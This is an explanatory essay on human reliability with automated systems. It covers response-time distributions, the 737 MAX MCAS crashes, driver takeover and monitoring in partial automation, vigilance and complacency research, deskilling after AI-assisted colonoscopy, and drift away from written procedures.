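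The last column below repeats the calculation with σ at 0.28, which researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory derived from the times of crews in nuclear control rooms.

| Median time required | Time available | Failure, σ = 0.6 | Failure, σ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 60 s | 25% | 7% |
| 70 s | 60 s | 60% | 71% |
| 70 s | 120 s | 18% | 3% |

Less variation between crews helps a great deal when the typical crew has time to spare, but when the typical crew is too slow, it slightly reduces the number of crews quick enough to succeed. Training that only makes crews more alike would not help in the middle row.

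### Why an average misleads

In the first row of the table, with σ at 0.6, a quarter of operators would fail to finish in the 60 seconds available, even though the mean time required, about 48 seconds, would suggest to a designer that they had 12 seconds to spare. Operators would need 107 seconds for the failure rate to fall to 5 per cent, and 162 seconds for it to fall to 1 per cent. The slowest operators determine how much time a design has to allow, and the mean gives very little information about how long they take.

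Treating the time available as fixed can understate the chance of failure. In one of the NRC's examples, half of all crews finish a task within 20 minutes and 95 per cent within 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and varies a little, which makes the chance of failure about 0.29 per cent. If the analyst assumes a fixed 30 minutes instead, the calculated chance drops to 0.013 per cent, some twenty times lower. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), from Pacific Northwest, warns that single values can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews.

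Even with distributions, the answer is imprecise because it depends on their assumed shapes. In the same example, the result rose to 2.5 per cent when the NRC changed only the assumed shape of the distribution for the time available. The estimated probability of a rare failure depends on the far ends of the distributions, where there are few data.

### One worker and three exits

In an NRC study, *Human Reliability Analysis of See-and-Flee Actions*, Franklin, Grasso and Levine (2022) applied the method to a hypothetical leak of uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive and radioactive substance, at a nuclear fuel plant. A worker one metre from the leak sees a white cloud within ten seconds and has to be out of the area within 60 seconds of the release. They considered three workplaces and varied only the time needed to get out. In all three, they allowed 1 to 10 seconds for noticing the cloud, up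 to 7 for understanding it and 2 to 15 for deciding to leave.

| | Small room | Large hall | Outdoor tank yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to exit | 3 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| Time to get out | 7–20 s | 15–50 s | 17–60 s |
| Mean total time | 31 s | 50 s | 56 s |
| Timing failure | 0.3% | 27% | 41% |

The worker in the hall has to cross a slippery floor and swipe a badge. In the tank yard, the worker has to lift a 20-pound metal pin half a metre to open the gate. The mean time is under 60 seconds in all three places, so anyone comparing averages would have judged them all acceptable.

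Franklin and two colleagues separately estimated these times rather than measuring them, then combined the shortest and longest estimates. Their individual figures for failure in the tank yard were 4, 13 and 84 per cent, so the 41 per cent figure is unreliable. But all three ranked the workplaces in the same order, so the method seems more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often people will fail.

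More time would solve only part of the problem. On the same assumptions, another 30 seconds would cut the chance of timing failure in the hall from 27 per cent to under 1 per cent. But Franklin and colleagues also put the chance of other errors at 17 to 20 per cent, mostly because the worker might stay to finish a job that would be dangerous to abandon. Because this is a conflict between goals, a worker with more time might still stay.

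### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Designers make the same kind of estimate when they count on a pilot to correct a fault. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and both crashed after automatic commands pushed their noses down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations because the aircraft were American-made. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what Boeing had expected of pilots with what the crews did.

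The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. If a single sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the adjustable horizontal surface on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

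When Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that they would follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes cutting off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

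The NTSB does not specify how many seconds "immediately" means. Investigators for the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed four seconds. They also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

Based on its assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined how strict the system's safety requirements were, so how quickly Boeing expected pilots to respond affected how much protection the engineers had to build in.

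Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabiliser move as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning beside them, felt the control column get heavier and saw the nose go down. But the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor, which could cause that movement in flight, so the pilots got none of the other warnings that such a fault would set off. Boeing had tested the equivalent of the single-alarm case in the worked example.

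### What the three crews did

In the real flights, the false reading also affected the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft is about to stall, started as the aircraft took off. Alerts warned the pilots that the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew also got a master caution, a general alert that something needs attention. All this began before MCAS acted, since it stayed inactive until the flaps were up.

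The fault had already appeared on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, with a different crew. The left sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker ran for the whole flight. The pilots countered several nose-down movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain switched off the electric trim, switched it on again, saw the problem return almost at once and switched it off for good. The crew worked through three checklists and flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but did not mention the stick shaker or that switching off the electric trim had solved the problem.

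The next crew therefore took off without that knowledge. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. They corrected it, and about five seconds later it moved nose-down again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive, and then retracted them. MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes, or about once every 18 seconds. The pilots countered each activation, but not fully at the end.

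Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. These movements stopped and started, and each correction worked for a few seconds. A pilot could easily treat each one as a separate nuisance, especially with the column shaking and the instruments disagreeing. The crew had several minutes, far more than the four seconds Boeing had reportedly assumed, but they kept correcting the symptom and never diagnosed the fault.

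The Ethiopian crew diagnosed the problem much sooner. The first MCAS movement lasted nine seconds, and the captain began to correct it about three seconds after it ended. He corrected it only partly, so the aircraft was still out of trim after he fully countered a second movement. The pilots then discussed the cut-out switches and evidently used them. This stopped MCAS, but the nose was still heavy and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the pilots had switched the trim motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

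The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses. The three crews responded differently, and none as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how response times vary, but they show that a designer could not count on an immediate response.

### The pilots' share

One crew landed safely, so the fault was survivable. This is the best evidence that the pilots' performance mattered too. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the crew also needed several cycles to recognise the problem and had help from a third pilot who happened to be travelling in the cockpit.

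Other evidence supports that view. The Indonesian investigators reported that the Lion Air pilots had shown weaknesses in flying by hand, carrying out checklists and communicating, and that their instructors had noticed these in training. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* (2019) that the Indonesian report repeated the board's seven recommendations and added 25 more, addressed to seven organisations, including the airline.

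The FAA had also issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, before the Ethiopian flight. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight.

When it announced its 2019 findings, the NTSB (2019) stated that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which was a matter for the countries investigating the crashes. The findings therefore do not clear the pilots, although people sometimes cite them as doing so. In comments on Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, the NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but argued that the crew could have recovered the aircraft if they had followed the procedures then in force. It also wanted more attention given to how the airline had prepared its pilots.

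Better preparation would probably have shortened the diagnosis, and the Ethiopian crew would have had a better chance if they had trimmed the aircraft fully before cutting off the trim motor. But an airliner has to be safe with the full range of pilots airlines employ. Even if a well-prepared crew can cope, the designer still has to ask how many crews will be that well prepared, and how many of those will act quickly enough with the stick shaker going.

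### What the FAA has changed

The emergency directive of November 2018 was an administrative control, because it depended on pilots remembering and applying it. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft, and in November 2020 it ordered changes to the equipment before the MAX could fly again. The new software compares both sensors and stops MCAS from acting if they disagree significantly. MCAS can act only once each time the angle gets too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required simulator training. With these changes, a pilot no longer has to diagnose a single bad sensor quickly to keep the aircraft under control.

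Beyond a repair to one aircraft, the NTSB wanted manufacturers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots' responses. It also recommended systems that would show pilots which action to take first when several alerts come at once. In December 2020 Congress required new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities, but it later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements.

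In August 2024 the FAA issued a general rule on how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, the aim is to make the requirements more comprehensive and consistent. This should make it harder to overlook a combination of failures. But a manufacturer can follow a consistent procedure and still get a wrong answer if it misjudges how fast pilots react.

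Manufacturers have done some of the work on that question. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and made 15 of its own. The review's topics included assumptions about crews, pilots' response times and the choice of representative pilots. GAMA then published a method for predicting crew errors, *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), and a guide to choosing pilots for tests (December 2025).

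GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation* reports that, more than six years after the accidents, the industry's guidance still lacked detailed criteria for choosing a representative set of pilots. Test pilots are likely to recognise a strange fault faster than airline pilots, so an average time taken from test pilots would probably understate even the average for airline pilots.

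### Handing back the wheel

Researchers have measured response times much more often in cars, because driving simulators are cheap and drivers are easy to recruit. In a typical study, the car drives itself while the participant watches the road or does something else. The researchers then signal the participant to take over and measure how long he or she takes to move the wheel or pedals. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The mean time was about 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet.

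In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers on a simulated motorway took to resume control from the automation when asked to do so without an emergency. When drivers had been watching the system, their median time was about 4.6 seconds, but times ranged from 2 to nearly 26 seconds. When they had been reading, the median was about 6.1 seconds and the range was 3 to 21. The lack of urgency probably explains some of the slowest times, and those drivers might respond faster with an obstacle ahead. But a warning only as long as the median time would have been too short for half the drivers.

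The usual takeover time also ends early, when the driver has put a hand on the wheel but still has to work out where the other cars are and what they are doing. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed some 35 to 40 seconds before their steering settled. In the terms used for the uranium leak, the usual takeover time covers noticing and the start of acting, and may leave out much of the diagnosis.

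UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver watching. When such a system reaches its limits, it must prompt the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the prompt, though it may start earlier if the car or the system has a severe failure. For a predictable limit, such as the end of the motorway, the prompt must come early enough that the car could still stop in time by itself.

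If takeover times had a median of 6 seconds and a σ of 0.6, about one driver in five would need longer than ten seconds. For these drivers, the regulation has the car slow down and stop, an engineered control that doesn't depend on how fast they respond. Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous, but less so than having nobody drive the car. Partial automation requires the driver to watch constantly and gives no such grace period, so a driver whose attention has wandered may have only a second or two to take over.

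### Thirty minutes without operators

Nuclear safety rules limit how far a plant can rely on quick action by its operators. German rules require automatic systems to control a design-basis accident, one that the plant is built to withstand, for the first 30 minutes, in principle without any action by the operators. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that must pass before designers can count on an operator's action in a safety analysis. Operators may act sooner, but designers must automate any action that the plant needs before the minimum time has passed.

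These limits are deliberately much longer than most crews need for a familiar fault. They give the crew time to read the displays, compare explanations and notice a first mistake. The designer also doesn't have to estimate how long the slowest crews would take in accidents that have hardly ever happened. But the limits require more automatic equipment, which can fail or act when it shouldn't, as MCAS did.

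A waiting period protects a plant from operators who act too late, but operators can still act too early on a wrong diagnosis. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps started automatically, and the operators cut them back within about five minutes.

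## Watching automation: attention, reliance and fading skill

Automatic equipment gives operators more time in an emergency, but on ordinary days it leaves them little to do except watch. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, observed that layers of automatic safeguards make a plant opaque to the people who run it, and that for much of the time they only check that it stays within limits. These operators have fewer chances to press the wrong button, but they are more likely to miss the moment when the equipment can no longer control the plant, or to be out of practice when they take over.

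### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book, they were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more submarines as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he examined the airmen's working conditions and then simulated them in a laboratory.

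In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank white dial, one step a second, for two hours. About a dozen times in each half hour the pointer jumped two steps at once, and they had to report it. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half hour, 26 per cent in the second and 28 per cent in the last. Later experiments found the same pattern with many other tasks. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

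Mackworth also tried to prevent this decline in performance. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour rest or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in participants, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second break every five minutes made the decline much smaller. These results directly support the environmental view, because the same kind of people did the same task and only the conditions changed.

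Psychologists still disagree about what declines. An observer can miss more signals because they have become harder to tell from the background, or because he or she now wants more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a measure of caution, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of signals that the observer reports, F is the share of non-signals reported by mistake, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If H falls from 84 to 72 per cent while F falls from 2 to 0.8 per cent, d′ stays at about 3.0 and c rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The observer still tells signals from non-signals about as well as before but has become more cautious about reporting them. If F had stayed at 2 per cent, d′ would have dropped to about 2.6.

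Early studies gave conflicting answers. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found more caution and no loss of sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a clear loss. Klein and Feltmate discuss another possibility, that observers stop attending for a while. Someone who is looking elsewhere reports neither real signals nor false ones, and in the data this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of more caution and less sensitivity.

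Growing caution can be perfectly sensible. If a fraction p of events are signals, and a miss is no worse than a false alarm, an observer makes the fewest errors by reporting a signal only when the evidence favours it by more than

(1 − p) ÷ p

to one. With one signal in 100 events the evidence has to be 99 times more likely under a signal than without one. With one in 10,000, it has to be 9,999 times more likely. A missed fault usually costs far more than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold, but a more reliable machine still gives its watcher better grounds for dismissing a faint sign of trouble.

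The half-hour limit does not always hold. In several experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. Brighter and longer signals help, as does training with frequent signals, and the benefit of that training persists when signals later become rare.

### Checking less as trust grows

Mackworth's subjects had to spot the double jumps on their own. When a machine does the monitoring and is usually right, the person has a reason to check less often. Researchers call the resulting drop in checking automation complacency. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993).

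In one experiment, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults. The system missed some faults, which the participants had to catch. For some participants, the system always caught the same proportion of faults. For others, it alternated between catching 14 in 16 and catching 9 in 16. Participants detected about 82 per cent of the missed faults when the system's reliability varied, but only about 33 per cent when it was constant. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes.

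When the gauges were their only task, participants caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether its reliability varied or not. So they could do the job, but when they had other tasks, they gave their attention to the ones that visibly needed it. This is difficult for designers because machines are normally meant to be consistent, and few people would want an autopilot that became unreliable every ten minutes to keep the crew attentive.

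A related error, automation bias, occurs when people rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had 80 students monitor gauges in a flight simulation. Half had a computer aid. The researchers told these students the aid was not perfect but the gauges were. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

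Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings seriously weaken the old assumption about operators, because more conscientious people would not necessarily do better.

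Calling an operator "complacent" implies a judgement that the data may not support. Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that an operator who seldom checks a very reliable system may be dividing attention correctly and will still occasionally miss a fault. A missed fault alone does not show that the operator checked too little. To judge that, we would need to know how often a sensible person with the same tasks would have checked.

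### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can erode an operator's skills. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the remaining tasks, including taking over when the automation fails. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and operators recall knowledge about a process more easily if they use it often. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Yet taking over when something is wrong with the process requires more skill than running it normally.

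From this she drew her best-known conclusion, that the most successful automation, in which operators rarely have to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. However, nobody can program a simulator with unforeseen faults.

Bainbridge argued mainly from experience in process control. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested the idea on 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' skills at scanning instruments and moving the controls were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising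 instrument failures. Pilots who reported keeping their minds on the flight while the automation was flying had kept these skills better. The study was small and had no earlier measurements of the same pilots, so it cannot show how much skill each had lost, but it suggests that practising handling the controls would address the smaller part of the problem.

### Colonoscopy after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI systems can mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. The study compared colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000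 colonoscopies.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
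| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex.

Doctors who had become used to the AI may have searched less well without it, but they were not randomly assigned to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. The centres did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried in the second. The last row of the table also fits poorly with the deskilling explanation. In randomised trials this kind of AI has generally raised detection, yet here the rate with AI was lower than the rate before it was introduced. Busier clinics or patients with fewer adenomas could have lowered both later rates.

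Even if AI caused the whole decline, three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but formed a habit of waiting for the screen to show them where to look. The difference matters because a doctor could correct a habit much faster than relearn a skill. A study could help distinguish the two by withdrawing the AI for several months and measuring whether detection recovered.

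### Two crashes with BlueCruise

A driver using partial automation faces the first two of these problems while driving, when a delay of a few seconds can be fatal. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes involving BlueCruise, a Ford system that steers and controls speed on certain mapped highways. The driver may let go of the wheel but must watch the road and be ready to act.

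On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda was stopped in the same lane, and investigators could not establish why. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 12 seconds. A woman driving ahead, in a car without cruise control, had changed lanes quickly to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. He later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." Neither he nor the car braked or steered before the Ford hit the Honda, killing its driver.

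Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise drove at about 72 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved round them and then lost control. The Ford hit the Elantra, and again neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid it. The drivers of the Prius and the Elantra both died, one standing in the road and one getting out of his car. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08.

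Both cars had automatic emergency braking switched on, which brakes only if the radar and camera together detect an obstacle with high confidence. In Philadelphia, the combined sensors registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where braking required 5. A forward collision warning may have sounded in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help.

The cruise control could not make up for this. Ford had designed it not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because at long range the sensors can misidentify a sign or a bridge as a car, and needless braking endangers the traffic behind. That choice is defensible, but the owner's manual did not mention the limit. Although the NTSB concluded that the San Antonio driver understood the system's limitations, a driver could not have learned about this one from the manual.

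### What the camera missed

BlueCruise tracks the driver's eyes with a camera on the steering column. If the driver looks away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gives an alert, and it eventually slows down if the driver keeps ignoring the alerts. A glance at the road of only 0.2 seconds restarts the five-second count.

The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. He spent four of the last five seconds looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds after each. The monitoring system recorded him as attentive throughout. In an earlier simulator study by William Horrey and Christopher Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, compared with 1.5 seconds for those who had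 looked away for less than 1.1 seconds. The drivers who had looked away longer also crashed more often, while the other group had no crashes.

In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A still picture showed her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person in the same position in another Mach-E look at a phone there. The system classified him as looking at the windscreen every time, because the camera faces the driver and cannot see what lies between the wheel and the glass.

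Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for a top rating.

| | Ford's system in the crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Single long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detect 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must detect |

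The stricter rules might have triggered a warning about the Philadelphia driver's phone use. Their effect in San Antonio is harder to judge. None of that driver's last three looks at the screen lasted three seconds, so only the rule on repeated looks could have triggered a warning. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but the look that set off the first alert began before that period. If he then watched the road for two seconds between the alerts, the count would have restarted and might not have reached ten before the crash.

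### The probable causes

The NTSB says the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's "failure to respond to the stationary vehicle ahead" due to distraction, probably by the navigation system. It describes the distraction as "stemming from overreliance" on the automation and disengagement from driving. It lists two contributing factors, the inability of the automation, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have been due to its driver's impairment. The Honda driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit.

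The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of "impairment from alcohol that may have been worsened by cannabis use" and distraction, likely from her phone. The distraction stemmed from "overreliance on and misuse of" the automation. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, and Ford's "inadequate integration of its active speed management system with its partial automation system" also contributed.

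Both statements put the driver first. The weaknesses of the driver-monitoring camera appear among the investigation's findings but in neither probable cause.

Speed is the clearest case where design could have helped. Ford's cars had cruise control that adjusts to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it, and the Philadelphia driver evidently did. Requiring it would not have been enough, because drivers could set it to as much as 20 mph above the limit. At that maximum, 65 mph, she would have had the Elantra in view for about 5.5 seconds instead of 5. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had almost 8 seconds, and the emergency braking would have been more likely to work.

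Drivers could also switch off emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB sensibly wants Ford to remove this option, but it played no part in either crash because both drivers had left emergency braking on.

Better automatic braking would have helped even a driver who never looked up. A US standard that applies to most new cars from September 2029 requires them to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and to brake at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that if the car in San Antonio had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to a study of earlier crashes, that reduction lowers the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision from about 76 per cent to under 1 per cent. But the agency judged that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' systems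 could handle in 2024. A designer can be responsible for selling a system with that limit even if the designer could not have removed it.

Drunk driving fits least well with the claim that operators' errors come from their environment. No display or speed setting explains why the Philadelphia driver drove after drinking. Equipment could still have stopped her. Congress required the regulator to issue a rule on impaired-driving technology in new cars by November 2024, but the regulator missed the deadline. Such technology would prevent the harm, but that would not mean the car caused the decision to drive after drinking.

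Overreliance lies between these cases. The experiments on complacency predict it in ordinary people, and a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found it in owners of three makes of car. They said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation than while driving themselves, and thought it safer. The share comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 per cent across the makes, which suggests that design or marketing affects it. But a driver who holds a phone out of the camera's view has more choice than one whose mind wanders. We don't know how often BlueCruise drivers behave like this on trips that end safely.

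### Do warnings and monitoring help?

Warnings bring drivers' eyes back to the road. Both Ford drivers looked up after their alerts, and both crashed within half a minute. In a study of a system that required hands on the wheel, drivers set off the first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. People who need reminding that often are not supervising continuously, and a quick touch of the wheel is enough to clear the warning.

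Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this more directly in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. On a test track, drivers spent 30 minutes in a car with highly reliable automation. The vehicle in front then moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large rubbish bag, which the automation would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers, or 28 per cent, hit the object while looking at it. They had seen the danger but expected the car to deal with it. Better gaze monitoring would not have caught this error, because they were looking in the right place.

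Monitoring measurably improves where drivers look, but the evidence that it prevents crashes is much weaker. American crash reports can't show whether it does. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation and Ford reported 35, but the NTSB suspects that much of the gap comes from how the companies learn of crashes. Tesla's cars usually report them to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an internet forum.

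The IIHS compared crash rates for two manufacturers' cars with partial automation against those for similar cars with only collision warnings, emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. Adding partial automation did not lower the crash rate further. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems, but it gives no reason to think that the extra automation makes up for the reduction in drivers' attention.

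Some designers try to keep the driver involved instead of detecting when attention has lapsed. In one approach, the driver and the car share the steering, and the car holds its lane a little less precisely. Drivers feel the imperfection, so they rely on the steering less and stay more engaged. This works only while their hands are on the wheel, so it doesn't suit BlueCruise, which is sold as a hands-free system.

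## Support: procedures, training, staffing and pressure

A driver using BlueCruise supervises the car alone, with an owner's manual for guidance. Pilots, ships' officers and plant operators work for organisations that give them procedures, training, colleagues and a schedule. Even with good displays and enough time, they can make errors if the procedure doesn't fit the job or if they trained on equipment the organisation no longer uses.

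### Written rules and working practice

Operators often depart from written procedures because whoever writes a procedure is usually thinking of one task, while the people who carry it out have several. Suppose a technician has an hour to restart six machines, and the written procedure takes 15 minutes for each. Following it for all six would take 90 minutes, so the technician has to finish late or leave out a third of the work. Someone who has done the job many times will probably skip the checks that have never found a fault. This is reasonable given the technician's experience, but a check for a rare and serious fault will also have found nothing for years.

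Investigators can therefore find a broken rule after almost any accident. If 50 rules apply to a job, and workers depart from each of them 3 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one departure is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

whether or not anything goes wrong. With 150 rules, it is 99 per cent.

In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people while operators were starting up a unit. BP's *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* states that the operators had omitted several steps of the start-up procedure, and had overfilled and overheated a tower. In a separate inquiry, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that operators had also filled the tower above the permitted level in most start-ups of the previous five years. Overfilling was necessary for the accident, but it doesn't explain why this start-up ended differently from the others.

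### Drift towards the limit of safety

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, tried to explain why working practice tends to move away from the written rules in one direction. He described three limits, beyond which the organisation goes out of business, the workload is more than people will accept, or the work is no longer safe. Managers look for cheaper ways of working and staff look for easier ones, and both tend to move the work towards the safety limit. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but managers have to keep it up for as long as the other pressures last.

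People get feedback about cost and effort every day, but seldom about how close they are to the limit of safety. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 5,000 uses on average, a crew that takes it 1,000 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no accident. A crew that sees none will reasonably conclude that the shortcut is safe. Extra layers of protection make the danger even harder to notice. A worker who weakens one layer sees no effect while the others hold, and may not know that colleagues elsewhere have weakened the others too.

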